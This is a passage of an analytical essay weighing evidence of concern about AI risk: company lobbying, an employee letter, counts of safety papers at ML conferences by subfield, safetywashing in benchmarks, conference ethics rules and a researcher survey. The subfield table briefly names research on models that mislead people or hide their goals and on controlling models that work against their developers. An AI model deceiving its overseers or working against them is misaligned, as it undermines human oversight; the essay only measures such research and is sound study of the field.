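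Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Both can be right, since companies can do a lot of safety work separately but can't lawfully agree in private on how fast to develop AI. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

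Antitrust law does not excuse opposition to legislation, however. American courts have long held that competitors may jointly lobby the government, even for laws that would limit competition among them. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals and antitrust suits should therefore be especially keen on a statute, which would solve all of these problems at once. SB 1047 would have set common rules for every large developer doing business in California, and most of them fought it. They may have had honest objections to its details or preferred federal rules, but neither explains why some developers asked the federal government to override state laws before any federal safety law existed to replace them.

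The sincerity of executives who endorsed a slower pace should be easier to judge in 2027, when they will have real bills to support, amend or quietly oppose. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the Democrats who take over Congress in January to be more willing to regulate AI, though the White House may resist. Outsiders can check Anthropic's conduct against Amodei's statements that the company will judge bills by his five elements and that federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further.

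### The political price

Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its policy positions could bring political retaliation. The warning means more than such general warnings usually do, because the government had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered it to suspend its best models. Amodei attributes part of the hostility from some government departments to Anthropic's lobbying for regulation. His explanation is hard to test, because both measures also had more immediate causes.

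The warning is reasonably good evidence that Anthropic's leaders knew their politics might hurt them and carried on. Shareholders can do little about it, because the founders' special shares carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally choose a majority of the board. This makes it easier for Anthropic to keep an unpopular position, but it also means the founders risk their investors' money along with their own. OpenAI and Google have taken positions on state laws that are closer to the administration's, and have had less reason to expect punishment for them.

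### Employees and executives

The July letter avoids some of the problems with executives' statements. Its signatories see unreleased models and internal incidents, most of them do not speak for their employers, and many hold shares that might lose value if development slowed. An ordinary engineer's signature also does very little to recruit staff, reassure customers or influence a bill, all of which an executive's essay can do.

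Signing took little courage at Anthropic and OpenAI, because Amodei signed the letter himself and OpenAI issued a statement supporting its aims. It took more at companies whose leaders had stayed silent. The 1,134 signatures are also not all independent judgements, since colleagues persuade one another and some people sign because their friends have. The signatories were a minority. On the first day, their number equalled about a tenth of the workforce at the four companies Parmy Olson counted, and some of them worked elsewhere. Many employees who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter's aims but never seen it, or may dislike petitions.

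The signatures are stronger evidence than executives' statements that well-informed people in the industry are worried. They are weaker evidence of what the companies will do, because executives, not engineers, decide which bills a company lobbies against. Outsiders can therefore check an executive's statements against the company's lobbying. When the two agree and the position is expensive for the company, as with Anthropic's support for SB 1047, the executive's statement is better evidence of the company's priorities than a thousand signatures on a conditional request.

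## The share of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, 2019 to 2026

The share of research papers that are about AI safety is a fair measure of how much attention researchers give the subject. No law tells academics what to study, and a paper usually takes several people months, while signing an open letter takes a minute. Academics who write about safety could have spent that time on a different paper, and papers largely decide who gets hired and funded. But the rules for deciding which papers count as safety papers differ so much that a figure means little unless its rule is stated.

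### A count of 55,794 papers

The best evidence is a 2026 count of papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). These conferences matter about as much in machine learning as the leading journals do in other sciences, and they accept only 20% to 30% of submissions.

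The compilers used a language model to sort every paper accepted since 2019 into one of four classes, based on its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. AI safety covers the most capable models and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. A paper on lending software that disadvantages women would normally go under ethics and fairness rather than AI safety. The language model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper.

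| Conference year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The three conferences have had similar shares, so the missing NeurIPS papers probably won't change the 2026 percentage much. Most of the growth came after 2023. If the share had stayed at that year's 1.5%, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 180 safety papers instead of 999.

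A second count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), found nearly the same trend using a similar four-way classification of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, with the same jump between 2023 (1.5%) and 2024 (4.0%). The two counts could share some errors because they cover many of the same papers and both use DeepSeek language models. But Silva also had a Google model classify a sample, and it agreed with the DeepSeek model 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all.

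They agreed less often, 85% of the time, on whether safety or ethics was a real goal of the paper or only a side note. Silva's first pass, which kept the doubtful papers, gave shares about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. The upward trend is therefore well established, but the exact share in any one year is uncertain.

Both counts leave out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. They measure how common safety research is in mainstream machine learning, not how much of it there is overall. They also cover only accepted papers, so part of the rise may come from reviewers becoming more willing to accept safety work.

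### What the papers are about

The table shows how the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences divide among the 17 subfields.

| Subfield | What it studies | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacks that reveal a model's weaknesses | 286 |
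| Safeguards | Filters and other protections | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising models whose work people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model could help to cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching models for harmful behaviour | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from several AI systems interacting | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their goals | 34 |
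| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | Limiting harm from a model that works against its developers | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI might develop | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models deliberately given dangerous traits for study | 5 |
| Biorisk | AI's contribution to biological threats | 3 |
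| AI welfare | Whether AI systems can be harmed | 2 |

The four largest subfields make up 73% of the total. The five topics closest to catastrophic risk are dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming, control, model organisms and biorisk. Together they account for 106 papers in eight years, or about one in every 500 accepted papers.

Both counts found very few papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk. Silva found 28 at ten conferences, while the count of three conferences included 101. Recent growth may explain some of the gap, because Silva stopped at 2025 and the 2026 conferences supplied 43% of the safety papers in the other count. The rest probably comes from differences in which papers the two classifiers counted under each topic.

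Some research on these topics doesn't appear at conferences. Companies put their tests for dangerous abilities in the reports they publish with new models, and many specialists post their results online without submitting them to a conference. Researchers may also keep quiet about biological threats for fear of helping an attacker. Interpretability could prevent a catastrophe if it revealed that a model was planning to deceive people. The compilers considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly and that people sometimes disagreed.

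Still, most of these papers are hard to read as expressions of alarm. By Silva's count, 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm at all. Most of the others describe something a model does, such as producing harmful output or complying with a jailbreak. Nearly 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, and about 1% study people.

### Who writes them

The three-conference count also records whether each safety paper's full text shows a link to an organisation, training programme or funder that specialises in safety. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose full text could be retrieved had one. The number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804.

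This suggests that interest has spread well beyond the small community that started the field. The compilers estimate that their search missed about 10% of the links to organisations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only from 16% to about 17%. Papers from any safety organisation missing from their list would also look independent, but reversing the result would take hundreds of them.

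Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on at most about a tenth of the safety papers, which is less than the companies' prominence suggests. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Academics and others wrote the rest, so the rising share of safety papers is mainly evidence about people outside these three companies.

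### Why the share rose

These researchers may have turned to safety because they came to fear a catastrophe, but they could have had other reasons, such as grants. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers, while the next most frequent philanthropic funder appears in ten. Those 120 papers are only 5% of the total, so Open Philanthropy's grants can't have paid directly for most of the growth. Money also doesn't explain which topics grew. A separate tally of itemised AI safety grants found only about $1 million specifically for interpretability, the largest subfield, though general grants to research groups probably paid for more. Grants may have had a larger indirect effect by paying for the early research and training that made the subject respectable. Governments have also become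 major funders since 2023.

Easy access to language models explains the timing better. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and a university group can examine the inside of a downloadable model on its own computers. Decent downloadable models became available in 2023, after ChatGPT. Research takes time to write and review, so a jump at the 2024 conferences is about what one would expect.

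The mix of topics fits this explanation too. In Silva's data, work on attacking, constraining and testing models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Agent foundations, which needs no model to experiment on, fell from 18% to less than 1%. But prominent researchers also began to warn publicly about extinction in 2023, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether opportunity or fear drove the change.

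Part of the rise may come from the counting rule. Silva counts research on resisting malicious inputs as safety if it concerns language models, but as reliability if it concerns narrow image-recognition models. When researchers who study such attacks switch from images to language, their papers start counting as safety even if their worries haven't changed.

It is harder to test whether fashion explains the growth in safety papers. Silva found that AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety grew until it overtook ethics. A general fashion for socially responsible research should have raised both shares, so the growth is specific to safety. It could still reflect a fashion for safety, since students tend to choose topics that conferences accept and employers want.

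Commercial usefulness may also help explain why some safety topics get more papers than others. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as safety research and then helped turn language models into products. Preprints about it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Companies that sell chatbots also need to stop jailbreaks. Research on whether a model is secretly working against its developer has much less commercial value and is still rare at the conferences.

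The rise is good evidence that safety has become a normal subject for machine-learning researchers, but weak evidence that most of the new authors fear a catastrophe. An individual paper also reveals less about its author than it once did. In 2019, one accepted paper in 300 was about safety, and choosing the topic was probably risky for a career. By 2026 the figure was one in 12, and the topic would attract plenty of researchers with no particular fear of AI.

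### How the definition changes the figure

Other counts use broader definitions and search different collections of papers.

| Papers searched | What counts as safety | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main conferences, 2019–2026 | Work on the most capable models and misalignment | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Similar, if safety is a real goal of the paper | 2,182 | 3.1% |
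| Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Papers with safety keywords, including much work on robustness and explainability | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| AI research of all kinds, 2018–2023 | Making AI work as intended with few side effects | About 45,000 | About 2% |

The count across twelve conferences comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove false matches. The table leaves out another 609 papers that matched keywords from both lists. The count also does not include the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, which lowers its share of safety papers.

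Roytburg and Miller counted about as many safety papers as Silva, but the two sets of papers were very different. Of the 1,882 papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva classed only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Some of the papers Silva classed differently used safety words in another sense, such as "conservative" methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Another broad review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found many papers on safe reinforcement learning, including how a system can explore without doing damage. Such work is useful for robots, but most of it has little to do with human extinction.

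The best known of these figures, 2%, comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's CSET. ETO defines safety research as work that helps AI systems do their intended jobs in the real world with few harmful side effects. The definition covers robustness, explainability, alignment, unwanted bias and monitoring. It normally leaves out research agendas and most work on privacy, and work on public policy is less likely to qualify. ETO labelled sample articles by hand, then built a classifier to apply the definition to its database.

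Semafor reported in 2024 that safety made up 2% of AI research by this measure. Safety papers had more than quadrupled in number between 2017 and 2022. From 2017 to 2021, the share was 5% among American authors and 1% among Chinese authors. Semafor also noted that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose backers want more attention to AI safety. ETO's broad definition raises the share, so it doesn't look chosen to make the field seem small, even though a low share would help the backers' case.

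ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* extended the data to 2023. The number of safety articles published each year had grown by 312% since 2018, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research because the whole field had grown too. ETO's broad definition captures about 20 times as many papers as the count of three conferences, but it gives a lower share because ETO compares them with roughly two million articles on every kind of AI, and because its data end just before the jump at the conferences.

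In ETO's newest tables, which cover 2019 to 2024, Chinese safety research grew by 365% and American safety research by 66%. The United States still had more articles, 11,829 to China's 6,772, though ETO searched only for articles in English. ETO defines safety research so broadly that Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. For outsiders interested in catastrophic risk, the narrower conference counts are more useful, especially when broken down by subfield.

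### What the companies publish

The mix of research a company publishes could reveal its priorities. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to judge, from titles alone, which of 59 research posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind were about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, despite Anthropic's reputation as the company that cares most about safety.

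Readers found serious problems with the comparison. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. The most damaging objection was that none of the three companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable.

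Suppose a company has 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects, and publishes 60 of the safety projects and 40 of the capability projects. Safety is 60% of its publications but 10% of its research. If the company then publishes only 20 capability projects, safety rises to 75% of its publications, although its research hasn't changed. Published papers can show that a company does some good safety research, but not what priority it gives that research. Figures for staff and computing power would be a better measure of priority if companies disclosed them.

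In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' as safety and reliability research, after dividing credit for joint papers among the institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the universities.

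Strauss and colleagues were more worried about what the companies left out. Only 4% of corporate papers, compared with 6% of academic ones, dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Corporate research concentrated on training and testing models before release. Companies have the best data on what happens after release, but they have little reason to publish that data because evidence of harm could lead to lawsuits and lost sales.

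Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' choice of topics on commercial motives, but also on a belief in existential risk, which they think draws attention to speculative dangers inside the model. If that belief did shape the research, some people at the companies take the danger seriously. But aligning and testing models also improves the product, so the choice of topics can't show which motive mattered more.

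The study also found signs that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest competition as one reason. If companies publish less of everything, outsiders will find it harder to judge them by their papers.

### Safetywashing in research

A paper on a safety topic may mostly report an improvement in general ability. Researchers usually demonstrate progress on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general ability, a developer can train a larger model, score higher and call the result a safety advance. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often the field's benchmarks allow this.

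Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and put them on a common scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a capability score. They compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, which they scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

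| Benchmark | What researchers use it to study | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
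| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first five benchmarks in the table are above that, so they measure hardly anything separate from general ability. GPQA, for example, consists of very hard science questions, and more capable models answer more of them correctly. The benchmarks with low or negative correlations mostly test how a model tends to behave, not what it knows. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlations, because plausible arguments about which topics count as safety often turned out to be wrong.

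They also found that Google DeepMind had used such a benchmark, reporting results on one version of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's makers had included that version only for comparison. Scores on that version had a 76.8% correlation with general ability.

Alignment training and scalable oversight, the areas where these high correlations are most troubling, account for 621 (27%) of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences. Many of the papers use other measurements, and a benchmark that is misleading for comparing different models can still be informative about a single model, so the 27% is not an estimate of how much of the field is safetywashing. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Its correlation with plain accuracy was 95.5% across chat models, but researchers can still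 use it to compare two methods of adjusting a single model's confidence.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety tests are about potential harm, not proficiency, so a more capable model can deserve a worse score. GPT-5 knows far more than GPT-2, so it could help with a weapon design that GPT-2 could never produce. A low correlation with ability is therefore not enough to show that a safety benchmark is good, and in some cases a good benchmark should have a negative correlation.

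The choice of scoring method can also create or remove the correlation between safety and capability scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test when correct answers on both safe and unsafe records counted, and 0.16 when only the safe records counted. The benchmark's official score also has a basic flaw, because a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

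Three of the four benchmarks had enough results to compare the same 18 models, and they ranked those models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model can look safe because it is too weak to do the task.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found the same kind of disagreement among 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same safety concept often ranked models differently, while tests of the same capability mostly agreed. A concept such as harmfulness may have several unrelated parts, so the paper doesn't conclude that the safety tests are badly made. But when tests disagree, a company can choose one on which its model does well.

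Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly scores on every new safety benchmark correlate with general ability. Outsiders could then check whether a model's safety score had improved more than its gain in ability would predict. Without that comparison, a higher score in a paper or a product announcement is weak evidence that anyone has made the model safer.

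## Conference rules and tracks on the harms of AI

Conference rules show what researchers are willing to demand of one another, beyond the individual choices of topic that paper counts measure. Researchers, many of them academics, organise the main machine-learning conferences, and no law requires them to ask authors about harm. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, describe such rules as governance from within a scientific community.

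The rules also take reviewing time and space in the programme, both of which are scarce. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and accepted 5,290. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, warned that late and poor reviews threatened the conference's long-term future. A conference that also asks reviewers to consider harm adds to work it already struggles to get done.

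### The 2020 broader impact statement

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require every paper to carry a statement on the work's potential broader impact, including its ethical aspects and its good and bad consequences for society. Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics* linked the new standards to several dubious papers, including one on generating fake comments on news stories. The rule therefore began as a response to present-day misuse rather than to fears of catastrophe.

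NeurIPS would not reject a paper for its statement alone, and researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that a statement was not applicable. But *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* quotes the call as saying that the conference could reject unethical research "regardless of scientific quality or contribution".

Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher in Toronto, complained that the rule would "lead to trivialization of important issues", according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). He suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors should have to describe their own impact instead. He had a point about companies' influence over the field, since 39% of the papers NeurIPS accepted that year had at least one author from industry. Joe Redmon, who created a widely used system for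 detecting objects in images, replied that he had given up computer vision research because he worried about its uses. Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute, said that researchers who leave impact to ethics specialists misunderstand their responsibility.

Prunkl and colleagues also warned that authors might come to treat ethics as a formality, and that readers might feel safer than they should if a statement left out the worst risks. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) argues for earlier review on the grounds that conferences enforce their rules only after researchers have settled on their data and models. A rejection at that stage can't undo the work, and the researchers can still publish it elsewhere.

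### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, with a median of 138 words. About 10% of authors opted out, from 1% of those writing on the social aspects of machine learning to 25% of theorists. The shortest statements read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and almost half had spent less than one hour.

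Severe harm got little attention. The word "privacy" appeared 403 times and "bias" or "biases" 641 times, while "safety" appeared 202 times, so at most one statement in nine used it. Ashurst and colleagues listed the 30 most common words related to social impact, and none refers to death, weapons or loss of control. Counting words is crude, and a few authors may have discussed such dangers in other terms. But an earlier close reading of 300 statements found much the same concerns, with bias coming up in 24%, reliability in 21% and privacy in 19%.

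Researchers in other fields have also left out the largest risks when asked about harm. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience researchers to list any environmental, health or social risks of their projects. Very few applicants mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The short NeurIPS statements may therefore reflect a lack of training as much as a lack of concern.

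### The checklist and the standard answer

A year later, new programme chairs replaced the statement requirement with a checklist, because authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they wanted to place "minimal burden on authors". One question asked whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society, and they could answer "no" without having their paper rejected for it. They now had to fit any such discussion within the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine.

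Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* that only 32.9% of papers in 2021 discussed their impact on society. In 2020, 90% had made at least some attempt. The two studies used different methods, but that can't explain such a large drop. It suggests that most authors had written a statement mainly because they had to. Those who still wrote one in 2021 gave better evidence of interest, since they could have used the space to describe another experiment.

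Liu and colleagues read 231 of these voluntary discussions closely. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 2% had put one into practice. Authors often blamed malicious users or left the problem to whoever applied the method. They also tended to name the same few harms, which ranged widely in severity, from fake videos to help with biochemical weapons.

The checklist was still in use in 2026. The copy in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) says that NeurIPS will reject papers without a checklist before review, but that answering "no" or "not applicable" is generally not a reason for rejection. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), a paper on drawing varied text from a model, answers "not applicable" to the question on broader impacts, on the grounds that the work is foundational and any impacts "would be inherited from whatever downstream system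 uses it". Liu and colleagues found authors making almost the same argument in 2021.

The answer may well be correct for that paper. But authors can write such a sentence whether or not they fear a catastrophe, so outsiders can learn almost nothing about them from it. The organisers' decision to keep the question is only slightly more informative, because leaving a line in a template takes almost no effort.

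ICML also requires impact statements, according to *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). Its 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), includes a question about the work's impact on society. Authors can fully answer such general questions by discussing only privacy or bias. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes a much more specific form for work meant to reduce existential risk, in which authors state which hazards the research addresses and in what future scenario it could prevent "the sudden, large-scale loss of life". A conference that adopted such a form would show that it was considering catastrophic risk. If it required all authors to complete the form, however, they would probably start answering with a new standard sentence.

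ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, which cover the main conferences on language technology, state that some of these conferences can reject a paper without review if it has no section on its limitations. A section on ethics, however, is optional.

### What ethics reviewers can do

NeurIPS introduced ethics review together with the impact statement. Ordinary reviewers flag a paper that worries them, and specialists then examine it.

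| Year | Main-track papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Rejected after ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13, counting only those with strong technical reviews | 22 | 4 |
| 2021 | 265 | 105 | 1 |
| 2022 | 362 or 419, depending on the report | 128 | Not reported |
| 2023 | 395 | 396 | Not reported |

The number of reviewers grew eighteenfold in three years, mostly under new leaders, so ethics review lasted, unlike the impact statement. Reviewing was voluntary, and only 128 of the 328 people NeurIPS invited in 2022 agreed to do it, according to *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). The paper also reports that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up similar reviews and cited NeurIPS as one reason.

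Ethics reviews were a small part of the reviewing at NeurIPS 2021. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, counted at least 452 of them in a year with 9,122 submissions. If each submission also received three ordinary reviews, fewer than 2% of all reviews were about ethics.

The reviewers' expertise shows which harms the organisers expected. In 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers knew about discrimination, bias or fairness. Catastrophic risk was not one of the seven areas. The nearest was inappropriate applications, for which the form's example was human rights. The areas were much the same two years later, when NeurIPS (2023) reported that discrimination, bias and fairness was the most common reason for flagging a paper, with 122 cases. A paper that made it easier to design a toxin might therefore have gone to an expert in privacy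 law.

Such a paper might not have reached an ethics reviewer. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. The organisers later searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on surveillance and on generating faces and voices that nobody had flagged. A similar search for work on pathogens or self-copying models would take little effort and be a modest sign that organisers were looking for severe harm.

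The power to reject papers has also had little effect. In 2021 the ethics reviewers could only advise the programme chairs, who made the final decisions. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors fixed ethical problems, and all eight sets of authors did. They rejected one paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. ICLR (2023) also had five conditional acceptances. Bengio and colleagues described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive", and a year later reviewers were still asking whether a sound paper could be rejected for ethical problems alone.

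Conferences have good reasons for restraint in refusing papers, since ethics reviewers often disagree and a power to suppress research on vague grounds would be easy to abuse. But a conference that regarded some results as too dangerous to publish would need a rule for refusing them and reviewers able to recognise them. Bengio and colleagues list the usual problems, which are mostly about bias, privacy, consent and data. The closest to catastrophic risk are tools for misinformation and the careless disclosure of security flaws.

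### Subject areas, workshops and separate meetings

Conferences can also encourage work on harm by giving it a place in the programme. The easiest way is to add a subject area to the call for papers, though subject areas mainly help to match papers with reviewers. The label can also be misleading. In 2020 NeurIPS accepted 77 papers under "social aspects of machine learning". The count of safety papers that year was only 26 for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR combined, so by that count at least 51 of the 77 were not about safety.

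Workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to a conference, need a room and a few willing organisers. NeurIPS hosted one on ethical, social and governance issues in 2018 and similar ones in each of the next three years. Researchers could choose whether to attend, whereas the 2020 rule applied to every author.

Separate conferences take more effort to organise because they have no existing audience. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its second conference in Paris in 2026. It drew more than 800 researchers and other experts from 65 countries, according to The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, and they discussed the risks of autonomous agents and ideas for independent oversight. AAAI Press, which publishes the proceedings of one of the largest AI conferences, also publishes IASEAI's papers, so researchers can get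 some academic credit for presenting there. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, is more technical, and much of its subject matter, such as attacks that extract private training data, has little to do with catastrophe. Attending either conference is a better sign of interest than ticking a box, but the people who attend already care about the subject, so their attendance is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

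### Position papers and AAAI's alignment track

Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment, so they suit questions about dangers that do not exist yet. NeurIPS opened a track for them in 2025 and received nearly 700 submissions. After withdrawals and initial checks, it considered 496 and accepted 40, or about 8%, compared with almost 25% in the main track. NeurIPS (2025) explained that it wanted to give each accepted paper more attention. The track needed many emergency reviewers and missed its deadlines.

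ICML has a similar track. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) examined the 96 ICML submissions it could obtain, 73 of which ICML had accepted. These figures don't give the track's acceptance rate, because many rejected papers stay private. The study gives "ML safety should be a mainstream research agenda" as an example of one type of claim. Both tracks accept arguments about any part of machine learning, so their existence shows that organisers want debate but doesn't show that they are worried about catastrophe.

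The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) announced a special track on AI alignment for its 2025 conference. New programme chairs kept the track in 2026, even though the main track received nearly 29,000 papers that year and the organisers had strong reason to simplify.

The track may nevertheless contain papers that AAAI would have accepted anyway. If a conference that accepts 100 alignment papers a year moved them all into a new track, its programme would seem to focus more on safety without including any more safety papers. One of the first alignment-track papers listed in dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) is about explaining AI's decisions by finding interpretable parts, and it would probably have suited the main track just as well. Safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR also rose to about 8% of the total mostly through ordinary reviewing.

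Reviewers for AAAI's special track on alignment use different criteria from those for the main track, according to the call reposted by MyHuiban, so the track could admit good alignment work that main-track reviewers would reject. AAAI could test this by sending a sample of alignment submissions through both processes, much as NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two committees. If the main track would have accepted nearly all the same papers, the special track has changed little except where they appear in the programme.

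## What AI researchers say in surveys and open letters

Surveys can ask researchers directly why they act as they do, which paper counts and conference rules don't show. An anonymous answer takes a few minutes and commits nobody to anything, so it is better evidence of what researchers believe than of what they would give up to act on it. Statements that carry no commitment mislead most when the speaker gains by being believed, and an anonymous professor gains much less from sounding worried than a company does.

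### The 2023 survey of AI authors

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited nearly everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, to take a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers replied, 15% of those with working email addresses. The invitation did not mention risk. It offered $50 because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate.

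The survey asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median researcher put 5% on the worst outcome, and 38% of researchers put at least 10% on it. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

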